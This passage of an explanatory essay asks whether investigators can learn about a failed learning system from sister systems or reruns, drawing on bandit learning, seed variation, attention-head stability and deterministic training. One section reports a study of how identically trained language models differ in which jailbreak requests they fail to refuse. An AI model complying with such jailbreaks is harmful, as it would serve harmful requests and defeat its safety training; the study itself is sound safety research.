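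Researchers call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine, and call a learner that always picks the apparently best option greedy. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) gives a version of the example above as the classic case against greedy learning. More tries at the start reduce the risk of settling on the worse option but do not remove it. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) notes that a greedy learner never returns to the better option if all its first tries failed and the other option succeeded at least once. With n first tries of each option, the probability of this is 0.4ⁿ × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), which is 20% for one try, 12% for two and about 1% for five. Even with five tries of each, the learner could still stay with B for good if A succeeded once and B three times.

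### Occasional exploration

The usual remedy is to make the learner occasionally try an option that looks worse. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes a common method, epsilon-greedy, which spreads this exploration evenly over time. At each step, the learner picks an option at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the higher average.

With ε = 0.1, a learner stuck on B tries A about once every 20 steps. Suppose A has failed once and B's average has settled at 0.5. The learner then has to try A ten more times, on average, before A's average rises above 0.5, which takes about 200 steps. In the long run, nearly all the learners prefer A. They still try B in 5% of steps, so their average reward is 0.595, compared with 0.6 for a learner that always picks A and 0.5 for one that always picks B.

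Exploration weakens the effect of early chance events only gradually, so an investigator who examines the learners during the first few hundred steps may still find some on A and others on B. Exploration can also be dangerous. Operators could let a warehouse robot try a different aisle at random, but they would not let it test what happens when it doesn't stop.

Developers also cannot rely on users to explore enough by themselves. Banihashem and colleagues modelled a series of people who each make several choices in a row and can see the results of everyone before them. Each person had a reason to experiment a little, because a discovery would improve their own later choices. The group could still give up on the better option after a limited number of tries, however many choices each person had. The proof assumes two options, a small penalty for each try and a particular form of prior belief.

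Greedy learners don't always get stuck, though. Banihashem and colleagues cite earlier results in which such learners do well because their situations vary enough, and *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* finds that having many options can produce exploration as a side effect. A robot that has to take many different routes may therefore correct an early mistake without deliberately exploring.

### Later learning can overwrite the state that failed

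A system that learns in use usually keeps learning after it fails. If robot A goes back to work the next morning, investigators who arrive a week later will examine weights that another week of driving has changed.

A single training step can erase the earlier weight of the single-weight network from the first section. With a learning rate of 0.125, one step on the example (x = 2, y = 2) sets any weight to exactly 1. Networks with w = 5 and w = −3 both end up with w = 1, so nobody can recover the earlier weight from the result. Steps in large networks rarely erase so much at once, but further training can severely damage what a network learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names this risk as one reason why many developers keep the weights fixed and store experience outside the model.

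Fixed weights do not prevent later experience from masking earlier experience. Yang and colleagues call an agent's performance path-dependent if the expected score on a task q,

P_q(H) = E[score on q | the agent has already worked through history H],

varies with the content or order of H. They gave eight agents a coding task, then five other tasks, the same coding task again, five more tasks, and the coding task a third time. They had chosen each set of five either to help with the coding task or to interfere with it. Only these intervening tasks added to the agents' memories.

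The most recent set of tasks had the strongest influence. Seven of the eight agents recovered when helpful tasks followed interfering ones, and five of the eight lost part of their gains when the order was reversed. An investigator who tests such an agent after it has done more work may therefore be unable to reproduce the failure, or may see one that would not have occurred earlier.

People can change stored memories too. A Claude user can edit or delete individual entries, and a full reset is permanent. Anthropic does not log edits by individual members of an organisation. When a user deletes a conversation, the memories that came from it remain, without the record that would explain them.

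### What keeps instances alike

Many released systems do not learn in use. In *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a 2026 Newsbeast article in Greek on AI in hospitals, Farhad Abtahi of Sweden's Karolinska Institute explains that most medical devices with AI are "locked" after approval. They do not learn from new data, and every improvement requires retraining and a new validation. If such a device also stores no memories, a second device of the same version has the same trained state as the one that failed.

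Systems can also keep learning and stay alike if they share their updates. Cursor combines data from many users into one new set of weights for Composer, so individual programmers don't each get a different version. The company is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would reintroduce differences. A robot manufacturer could also share updates by training one network on recordings from all its robots and sending the result to every site. Robot B would then be a good substitute for robot A, as long as both still had the version that failed.

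Sharing can also reduce the effect of individual accidents. If a thousand of the simple learners each try A and B once and pool the results before choosing, the chance that B comes out ahead is about three in a million. But if they act one after another and each follows the shared record, the first two tries determine what all of them choose, and the probability that the whole fleet settles on B is at least 0.2.

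A shared update also overwrites the failed robot's weights across the whole fleet at once. Every robot has those weights until the update, and none has them afterwards. The manufacturer needs to save only one file for each version. Robots that learn separately never have each other's weights, so each would need its own file.

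## Whether the differences matter to behaviour and to inner workings

Robots A and B soon have different weights, but this matters to an investigator only if it changes what the robots do or how they do it. The argument's second premise is that it does, so examining the source code or a sister system is no substitute for examining the system that failed.

Two learning systems can differ in their weights, their behaviour (the outputs they give for the same inputs) and their inner workings (the steps from input to output and the components that perform them).

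Two networks with identical weights behave the same and work the same way inside, given the same inputs and repeatable arithmetic. If their weights differ, the size of the difference is not enough to tell whether they behave or work differently. Networks that behave alike may still work differently inside.

### Three small networks

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by its own weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. Engineers call this a rectified unit. The output is the sum of the two results, each multiplied by an output weight. With hidden weights (1, −1) and output weights (2, 3), the network computes

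2·max(0, x) + 3·max(0, −x)

Swapping the two units together with their connections gives hidden weights (−1, 1) and output weights (3, 2). The network now computes

3·max(0, −x) + 2·max(0, x)

This is the same sum in a different order, so both networks output 2 for x = 1 and 6 for x = −2, although all four weights have changed. Averaging two working networks can nevertheless produce one that doesn't work. Here, averaging weight by weight gives hidden weights (0, 0) and output weights (2.5, 2.5), so both hidden units produce 0 for every input, and so does the network.

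A hidden layer with ten units can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways without changing the network's behaviour. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists several other changes that leave a small transformer's behaviour the same, such as doubling the weight into a rectified unit and halving the weight out of it. A large difference between robot A's weights and robot B's therefore doesn't show that the robots behave differently.

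A tiny difference in weights can change a decision. Suppose a robot stops whenever wx is above 0.5, where w is a learned weight and x is a sensor reading. If x is 10, a robot with w = 0.0501 computes 0.501 and stops, while one with w = 0.0499 computes 0.499 and drives on.

A third network shows that inner workings can differ even when behaviour does not. It has three hidden units, with hidden weights (1, 1, −1) and output weights (1, 1, 3). For positive x, the first two units contribute x each, for the same total of 2x as before, and the network matches the original's output for every other input too. But with the first hidden unit switched off, the original network outputs 0 for x = 1, while the new one still outputs 1. An investigator who learned from the original that the output at x = 1 depends entirely on this unit would be wrong about the new network.

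### Equal scores, different mistakes

Developers usually compare networks by their accuracy on test data, but networks with similar accuracy can still disagree on many examples. Summers and Dinneen's image networks were all about 90% accurate, yet two networks that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 10.7% of the test images on average.

This figure limits how often a sister network repeats a given mistake. Suppose both networks are wrong on exactly 10% of the images. They give the same wrong answer on s% and different wrong answers on d%. Exactly one of them is wrong on 2(10 − s − d)%, so in total they disagree on

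2(10 − s − d) + d = 20 − 2s − d

per cent of the images. If this equals 10.7, then s = (9.3 − d)/2, which is at most 4.65. Each network makes mistakes on 10% of the images, so the other repeats at most about 47% of them. If an investigator shows a sister network an image that the failed network got wrong, the sister will more often than not give a different answer.

Summers and Dinneen also averaged the outputs of pairs of networks, which avoids the problem with averaging weights. This raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. If the networks had learned the same thing, averaging would have changed nothing. In the small language model they tested, the most likely next word differed between two training runs 17.4% of the time.

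### Underspecification

These disagreements arise because the training data and the test do not determine which of many networks a run will produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. Such models may respond very differently to other data, and nothing in the process selects the one a developer would prefer.

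D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. They cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the suspicious spots in the training photographs. Using the ink improves any network's score on such data, so a sister network would probably have the same fault. If the training process is merely underspecified, one network may have a fault that its sister lacks.

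D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They tested all 50 on ordinary images, on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially degraded copies of those images, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation among the 50 networks (percentage points) |
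|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |

All the networks got worse on degraded images, but some got much worse than others. If the results follow a bell curve, most of the networks scored between about 15% and 25% on pixelated images, although they were almost equally accurate on ordinary ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images didn't reliably predict its accuracy on degraded ones, and success with one type of damage didn't reliably predict success with another.

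The networks had similar scores on ObjectNet but often gave different answers. Two networks disagreed on 50.9% of its photographs, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same types of object. Some of the increase is expected, because the networks got three out of four ObjectNet photographs wrong and could be wrong in different ways.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 networks that all continued from the same pre-trained weights, which makes them more like the warehouse robots. These networks were more accurate and disagreed less often, on 9.4% of the ordinary photographs and 25.3% of the ObjectNet ones. Their accuracy still varied on images with changed contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

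Researchers trained ten networks to detect eye disease caused by diabetes, varying only the random starting weights in the final stage of training. Two networks were equally good at estimating their own chance of error on images from four familiar types of camera, but differed markedly on images from a fifth type that neither had encountered. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D’Amour and Heller, 2021) gives an example that concerns inner workings more directly. Models that predicted kidney injury from health records varied in how much they relied on the patient's physiology and on signals from how the hospital was run. A doctor would want to know which of these lay behind a warning, but overall accuracy does not show it.

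### Language models under several seeds

Newer studies of language models find a similar mixture of agreement and disagreement. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) examined Pythia, a family of research models with several public training runs. The study used five runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

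A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To compare two models p and q on the same text, Fehlauer and colleagues calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)]

where the sum covers all tokens s. The result is 0 if both models give the same probabilities, and it increases as they come to differ. If p gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and q gives each 0.5, it is about 0.37.

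All the models began by giving almost equal probability to every token. They became more alike until about step 256, while they learned how common each token is. Then they began to use context and quickly became less alike until about step 2,000, even though every model was getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly grew more alike again, but the smallest models ended up about as different from one another as they had been at the start.

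The remaining differences between the models were small for frequent tokens and function words such as "the", and larger for nouns, verbs and adjectives. They were largest for rare tokens, on which the models finished training further apart than they had begun. This matters for accident reports, which often concern rare situations. The test text was in English and only 4,662 tokens long, so the exact pattern may differ elsewhere.

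Three studies from 2026 compare the scores of repeated runs on particular tasks:

- *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained models with three seeds and scored their grasp of grammar from 0 to 1 in 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up. The typical gap between the best and worst seed was only 0.02, and it was no more than 0.16 in nine out of ten cases.
- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a model with 3 billion weights benefits from practice on artificial strings of brackets before it sees ordinary text. Without this practice, three seeds had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5 on a range of tasks, and the practice added 1.7 to 1.9 points each time. On a grammar test, however, its apparent effect varied from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so the seed determined whether it seemed to help or harm.
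- *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) used similar practice with smaller models and found that some identical set-ups learned more efficiently in one run and less efficiently in another.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three models trained with the same recipe to reason in Greek. All three always reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning was similar in length, averaging 132 to 152 words. The widest gap was in the share of tasks where a model left out the final answer line the instructions asked for, which ranged from 3% to 41%. An investigator who had only the 3% model would probably regard a missing answer line as a rare accident.

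Three runs are too few to estimate this variation well. In the Greek experiment, the standard deviation of accuracy was 4.4 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 2.3 to 27.7. The run that failed may also be an outlier. Das and colleagues cite a larger set of repeated Pythia runs that were broadly stable but included a few clear outliers.

### Do networks find the same features and circuits?

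None of these tests shows whether models that give the same answer arrive at it in the same way. Under the universality hypothesis, they often do, because networks trained separately on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that stands for something, such as a curved edge in an image, and a circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020, in a passage quoted in Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), that if the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile "a kind of 'periodic table of visual features'". If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study important models one by one. Olah and colleagues also allowed for cases in between, where only some findings carry over from one model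 to another.

Most of the evidence from language models concerns attention heads, components that move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1, and copies more information from tokens with larger shares. A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. An induction head uses the information copied by a previous-token head to continue a repeated sequence. If a text has mentioned "robot Kestrel" and the word "robot" appears again, the induction head raises the probability that "Kestrel" comes next.

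Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied four training runs of a model with 3 million weights and two layers of eight heads each. The runs had different starting weights and data orders. For each head and each token in a large sample, Wang and colleagues estimated whether small changes to the head that worsened predictions in general also worsened the prediction of that token. This gave each token 16 numbers, one per head. They then drew a map for each run, placing tokens with similar numbers close together.

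The maps looked strikingly alike. Word endings, numbers and repeated sequences occupied similar regions in all four, and each map had a separate outgrowth of spaces and line breaks. This outgrowth developed differently in two of the runs, and Wang and colleagues did not find out why. They also list which heads had taken on which role in each run, with heads numbered from 0 to 7 within each layer:

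| Run | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 | 6, 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0, 3 | 1, 3 |

A head's index means very little, because heads in the same layer can swap places without affecting the output, just like the hidden units in the small example. Head 6 has the same role in runs 1 and 3 only by coincidence. The number of induction heads is more informative. Two heads perform induction in runs 1 and 4, and only one does in runs 2 and 3, unless the classification method missed weaker heads. Switching off a single induction head might therefore disable the ability in run 2 but only weaken it in run 1.

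Trott examined previous-token heads in nine runs at each of four Pythia sizes. In almost every run, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. When Trott tracked the strongest such head through training, the curves for two runs of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. The heads' locations varied more. In the smallest models, the strongest head was usually in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run. Trott recorded where the heads attended but did not test how they affected the output, so heads that look alike in this study might still have different effects.

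### How stable is an attention head?

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on this question in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They used 26 transformer designs, with 2 to 12 layers and up to 124 million weights. They trained each of the 24 smaller designs 50 times and each of the two largest five times, for a total of 1,210 networks.

To measure the stability of a head h, they used the following procedure:

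1. Feed 100 short texts to the network and record h's attention shares for each text.
2. Do the same for every head in the same layer of another network of the same design.
3. Calculate how similar h is to each of these heads, averaged over the texts, and keep only the best match.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all the other networks of that design and average the results.

As a formula, this is

S(h) = average over networks n of [ max over heads j in n of ( average over texts of cos(A_h, A_j) ) ]

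where A_h and A_j are the two heads' tables of attention shares for a text, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the tables have the same proportions and 0 if they do not overlap. Since the procedure searches for the best match, it does not matter if training has put the heads in a different order.

In a design with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Across the deeper designs, heads in the middle layers were the least stable, and stability fell further when the texts were longer. In the later layers, unstable heads tended to affect prediction quality more, although these correlations were small and noisy. The components an investigator most wants to understand may therefore be the least likely to have a close counterpart in an identically built network.

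A high score doesn't guarantee a one-to-one correspondence between the networks' attention heads, because several heads in one network can have the same best match in the other. The method also compares where heads attend but not what they copy, so it could miss both similarities and differences.

When Bali and colleagues switched from Adam to AdamW, a version of the optimiser with a different form of weight decay, heads in the deeper designs became considerably more stable, and prediction quality barely changed. How much we can learn from a sister system therefore depends partly on choices that developers make before training, and those choices may not visibly affect performance.

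### The level of description

Whether two networks work in the same way depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Bali and colleagues found much more agreement in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its results, than in the heads. They measured agreement in the residual stream by checking whether two networks treat the same pairs of texts as similar. This measure ignores some differences that the comparison of heads would count, which may explain part of the higher agreement. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used a related measure on models trained with three seeds and found that the patterns of resemblance between layers were very similar across seeds.

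McCann suggests how networks can share so much and still look different in detail. Suppose one network represents "person ahead" by the activity (1, 0) of two units and "pallet ahead" by (0, 1). Another uses (0, 1) for the person and (−1, 0) for the pallet, which is the first network's code rotated by 90 degrees. Both networks can work equally well, because each network's later weights fit its own code. But an instrument that treats the first unit as a person detector would show 0 when the second network represents "person ahead".

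McCann tested nine Pythia models with 70 million weights each. A tool for finding features in one model did worse on another model's activity than guessing the average. With a single rotation between the two models, estimated from one batch of activity, it worked almost as well as on the original model. The tool itself can also cause part of any mismatch, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that unstable features rarely reappear when researchers retrain the tool with another seed. McCann's results come from a preprint by a single independent researcher and have not been replicated on large models. If they hold, researchers could use a rotation to translate findings from one network to another. But calculating the rotation requires the internal activity of both networks, so it helps with robot A only if somebody has kept robot A's weights.

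Some differences may remain even after alignment. McCann also trained several copies of a tiny transformer, with about 104,000 weights, to track nested brackets. He used one copy to predict how much each component mattered in the others. A correlation above 0.99 would have counted as success, but the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69. The first copy predicted fairly well which components mattered in another copy, but it was a poor guide to how much each one mattered.

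It is not clear whether these differences shrink as models grow. In Fehlauer and colleagues' study, the larger models became more alike late in training, and Trott found that curves for larger models of different sizes matched each other better. But Bali and colleagues found more disagreement in the middle layers of deeper networks. The models in these three studies had at most 410 million weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models, so the results are weak evidence about those.

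### Carrying findings over from a sister system

The second premise is therefore true of some findings but not others. Trott distinguishes research that seeks general claims about many models from research that describes an individual one. An accident investigation is the second type, but general claims can help it, and a sister system supports those best. If several separate training runs all develop induction heads at about the same stage, the failed system very probably has them too. A sister system is much weaker evidence of which head performs induction in the failed system, how many heads share the task, or what happens when one fails.

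If the sister is a copy of a frozen file, this restriction disappears, because anything true of one copy's network is true of the others. Robots A and B fall between these cases. They started with the same weights, so their units began in the same order, and a component that matters in the factory image is a sensible place to start looking in robot A. The fine-tuned image networks that Kwok and colleagues studied stayed in the same basin, which supports this. However, those networks continued training on the same data, and none of the experiments in this section tested systems that had learned from different sites, as the robots did. Investigators should therefore treat a match between A and B as a hypothesis to check.

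Investigators can draw some conclusions using only a recording of robot A's sensor data from before the accident, which they can feed to the factory network. If the factory network brakes where robot A did not, and the recording includes everything else that influenced the decision, then learning after delivery changed the response. If the factory network also fails to brake, the fault may have been there from the start, although robot A may have unlearned the original fault and later acquired another with the same effect.

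Robot B is harder to interpret. If it too drives on, this points to something the robots share, such as the factory training, but the two could also have reached the same error by different routes. If it brakes, the shared design did not make the failure inevitable. This is a modest conclusion, because one success reveals little about how common the fault is. Suppose a fraction p of all robots like these would fail on the recording, and n randomly chosen ones all pass. The largest p that is still compatible with this result at the usual 95% level satisfies

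(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p could be as high as 95% with one robot, about 26% with ten, and about 6% with fifty. A manufacturer with a large fleet can therefore learn much more from the recording than an investigator with a single spare robot. But the sample must include robots whose experience resembles A's, because we would learn little about a robot from a crowded site by testing fifty from quiet warehouses.

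The recording also matters more than general tests of similarity, because two robots may agree on thousands of ordinary aisles and still respond differently to a person half hidden behind a pallet. The image networks similarly matched on ordinary photographs but differed on pixelated ones. Investigators should compare the robots on the accident scene and on small variations of it, such as changes in lighting or distance.

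Trott considers the objection that automated tools will make it unnecessary to generalise, because researchers will be able to examine each new model directly. After an accident, investigators can do this only if the model still exists. If robot A's weights survive, they can use robot B to decide where to look and then test the idea on A. If the weights are lost, a circuit found in B is still evidence of how A may have worked, but nobody can check whether A used it.

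## Training the failed system again

If nobody saved robot A's weights, the manufacturer may still have the code and recordings that produced them, and could run the training again. Whether this would re-create the failed system depends on how the developer set up the original training and which records survive. The argument's third premise is that retraining cannot re-create it.

### What an exact repeat needs

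A rerun is sure to recover the original weights only if it matches the original run in every bit, which requires:

- the code and all its settings, such as the learning rate
- the starting state, which for robot A is the factory image
- the data, in the same order
- the seed, and the same formula for turning it into random-looking numbers
- the same versions of the software libraries
- the same hardware, unless the software compensates for differences
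- the same order of additions wherever rounding makes the order matter

The order of the data and the random numbers used in training can change without anyone noticing. In *OPEN-1B*, a report from the company Gensyn, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out that the order of the data usually depends on how many processors share the work, and that the same seed produces different sequences of random numbers on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU. *UniMaia* (2026), which describes a chess-playing model, reports that training went slightly differently on local computers and university servers although all the seeds matched. This was probably because the two set-ups read the examples in different orders.

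The order of additions is the hardest item to recover, because ordinary training programs do not record it. Even if everything else matches, a different order can change the rounding, and training amplifies those differences.

### Same seed, different refusals

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a same-seed rerun. The study tested whether two language models trained in the same way would refuse the same harmful requests.

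The experiment started with DataDecide, a public collection of language models trained on 25 data recipes, each a particular selection and mixture of text. It used three models per recipe, each with about a billion weights, that differed only in their seed. All 75 models then went through the same safety training, a further stage that includes examples of requests to refuse. Each model had two separate runs of this training, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models.

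Each model received each of 3,212 harmful requests 20 times, and another model judged whether each response was a refusal. Each model's profile lists the share of its responses to each request that were not refusals. If a model refused a request 15 times out of 20, the entry is 0.25. Chang and colleagues then calculated the correlation between pairs of profiles. The correlation is 1 if the entries rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation.

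With only 20 responses per request, even two identical models would have slightly different profiles. Chang and colleagues corrected for this noise in three steps:

1. Split each model's responses into two halves, make a profile from each half, and calculate the correlation h between them.
2. Estimate the reliability of the full profile as ρ = 2h/(1 + h).
3. Divide the correlation between models a and b by √(ρ_a ρ_b).

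For example, if h is 0.9 for both models, each has a reliability of about 0.947, and a measured correlation of 0.90 becomes 0.95.

To test the effect of the seed, Chang and colleagues twice retrained one of the DataDecide models from its own seed. The new runs started from exactly the same weights and used the same data in the same order, but they ran on a different type of GPU, and the team could not match every software version. The table gives the average corrected correlations for this model's recipe.

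| What two models have in common | Correlation of their profiles |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run, followed by separate safety training | 0.985 |
| The same recipe, seed and starting weights, but separate pre-training runs | 0.844 |
| The same recipe, but different seeds | 0.814 |

Repeating the seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between models with different seeds and models from one run. Models trained with different recipes had an average correlation of 0.779, not far below the average for models with the same recipe but different seeds.

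Chang and colleagues also trained two models, each with the starting weights of one DataDecide run and the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only starting weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared only data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither, so neither factor had a detectable effect by itself.

The change of hardware does not explain the result either. The two reruns used the same type of GPU and the same software, but their correlation with each other was only 0.851, compared with 0.839 and 0.842 with the original. These differences are small enough to be chance.

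### How far apart the reruns ended

In a short test with three runs from the same seed, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed between runs after a single step. The total difference was only about 2.5 millionths of the size of the weights, but by step 100 it had grown to about 2%.

At the end of training, after 69,369 steps, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 1.34 times the size of the weights. Between runs with different seeds, it was 1.42 times. Two unrelated sets of weights of equal size would be about √2 ≈ 1.41 times their size apart, because unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. By this measure, the rerun was nearly as far from the original as an unrelated network would be, but it still predicted text about as well as the original.

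Chang and colleagues did not turn on any setting that makes the arithmetic repeatable. Their experiment therefore shows what happens when training is rerun with the same seed under ordinary conditions, but not whether an exact repeat is possible.

Even the small benefit of repeating the seed is uncertain. The 95% interval around 0.844 (0.835 to 0.853) accounts for uncertainty from the choice of requests but not from the choice of training runs, and the team repeated only one seed. On harmless requests, the correlation was lower between same-seed models (0.819) than between models with different seeds (0.851).

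The gap between models from one run and models from different runs is better supported. It appeared in all 25 recipes and in smaller models with 150 and 300 million weights. The automatic judge missed many refusals. It put the average share of non-refusals at 53%, and a check of its labels lowered this to about 28%. But two of the researchers still found a gap when they labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. All the models came from the DataDecide family and had at most about a billion weights, so larger models might behave differently.

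### Repeating only the last stage

Developers often keep a pre-trained model even if they lose a later version. They can then repeat only the later training, which takes less compute and gives a closer match. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a pre-training run took about 745 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s, while safety training took about 30. The correlation of 0.985 came from models that shared a pre-training run.

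Even these models did not always agree on a particular request. When one answered a request at least nine times out of ten, the other did too in 75% of cases, compared with 61% for models from different seeds. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise, because each model's answer rate on a request comes from only 20 responses. A developer who repeats the last stage therefore gets a good substitute for studying general tendencies, but would still have to check whether it reproduces the failure.

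Robot A's factory image corresponds to the pre-trained model. But the later stage of its training was months of driving, which the manufacturer can repeat only with robot A's own recordings.

### Making training repeatable

Training runs with the same seed don't have to differ. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, for the view that people overstate the nondeterminism of machine learning and that careful control reduces it to well-understood engineering problems. The paper also describes a tool that records a training run's random choices and removes variation from its arithmetic. Researchers used it to reproduce six open-source models and one commercial model exactly.

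In deterministic training, the software fixes the order in which a GPU combines its partial sums. Threads may have to wait for one another, which slows training. In 2021, Summers and Dinneen put the slowdown at about 15% for cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network operations. More recent figures depend heavily on the method. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) gives 20–30% for the general deterministic setting in PyTorch, a widely used training library. In a small medical network, replacing the one operation that varied between runs slowed training by only about 1%.

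In large language models, much of the slowdown from deterministic training comes from calculating the gradients of attention. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the deterministic version of this calculation in FlashAttention-3, a popular attention program, processes up to 37.9% less data in the same time. By rescheduling the work, they made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast as before. These figures cover only the attention gradients, so the whole training run slows down by less.

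*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) removes the need to wait. It rounds every partial sum to a multiple of one small unit, then adds the multiples as whole numbers. Whole-number addition is exact as long as the total fits, so 26 + 51 + 77 hundredths makes 154 hundredths in any order. A complete training step for a model with a billion weights took within 0.5% of the usual time, and three runs of 2,000 steps produced identical weights. So far, the method comes from a single author and runs on one generation of Nvidia GPUs.

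Large developers already train this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's report on its own model, describes deterministic operations throughout training, with "minimal performance overhead". The company's engineers use them for debugging. If the loss suddenly jumps, they can repeat the same steps and look for the numerical cause. According to Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at the technology company ByteDance, deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry.

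The third premise is therefore false as a general claim, but two practical problems remain. The first is that a deterministic setting can miss an operation. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes a language model whose repeated outputs matched the first ones exactly at only 30% of positions. PyTorch's deterministic mode did not fix this, but disabling one cuDNN attention routine did. That model was already trained, but a missed operation could also spoil a training run. Developers should therefore check a repeat by comparing hashes, short codes computed from each file that almost certainly differ if the files differ at all.

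If the original run used the fast, nondeterministic mode, the exact order in which it added numbers is lost. The developer can switch on deterministic mode for the rerun, which makes the rerun repeatable, but it will still differ from the original.

### Repeating a run on other hardware

An outside investigator may not have the same GPUs as the developer, and deterministic modes do not remove differences between GPU types. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), PyTorch's determinism guarantee covers only one release on one platform.

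*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a method that lets an auditor repeat a training run on a different type of GPU. The company that trains the model calculates in a 64-bit format and regularly rounds the results to 32 bits. This usually removes the tiny differences between the GPUs' results, but not when two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, rounding to whole numbers would turn 2.4999 into 2 and 2.5001 into 3. The company therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. The method exactly reproduced the training of an image network with 23 million weights and the fine-tuning of a language model with 117 million, across three types of GPU.

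Both parties also store hashes of the weights at regular intervals. If their final hashes differ, they compare the ones halfway through, then keep halving the stretch that contains the first difference. With 1,000 saved hashes, about ten comparisons are enough to find where the runs first differed. This could show an investigator, for example, that a company had added undisclosed data at a particular point.

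For Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, Donaghy and colleagues instead wrote every operation to give the same result on ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs. They also kept the data in the same order regardless of the number of machines. The company published the data and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so that anyone can repeat a step on a single computer and compare the result. To recover the weights at step 5,050, for example, an investigator could load the checkpoint from step 5,000 and repeat 50 steps.

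This took about five times as long as training with optimised standard software, so the company had to train the model on far less text than comparable models. *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to leave the original calculation unchanged by making an ordinary processor imitate a GPU's matrix multiplication exactly.

If the only aim is to recover the final weights, saving them takes far less work than any of these methods. Repeatable training is more useful for checking how a company trained a model and for testing how leaving out some of the training data changes the result.

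### Live environments and human feedback

Deterministic arithmetic reproduces a system only if the training program receives the same data again. In a simulator, the developer can reset the world. In *GzDRL* (2026), the performance curves of five reinforcement-learning runs with the same seed coincided on a simulated hovering task, while five runs with different seeds varied considerably.

Nobody can reset the warehouse, so a second robot that started from the factory image and drove through the same building would meet different people and record different data. The manufacturer can avoid this by running the learning program on robot A's original recordings instead of letting a new robot drive. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the same record-and-replay method, which comes from ordinary debugging, to failures of language-model agents, and treats the model's responses as inputs to be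 recorded. Robot A's records would have to include every image and reward the program used, in order, and when each update happened.

Replies from outside services also need to be saved. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes a test in which researchers sent a model provider the same request 50 times with a fixed seed. The first three replies were all different programs, and only 18 of the 50 were fully correct. Without the original replies, a repeated training run that learns from them will receive different data.

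Reinforcement learning for language models has a similar problem even without an outside provider. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) explains that one program usually generates the model's answers while another adjusts its weights. To repeat the training, the developer must make both programs repeatable or save the answers.

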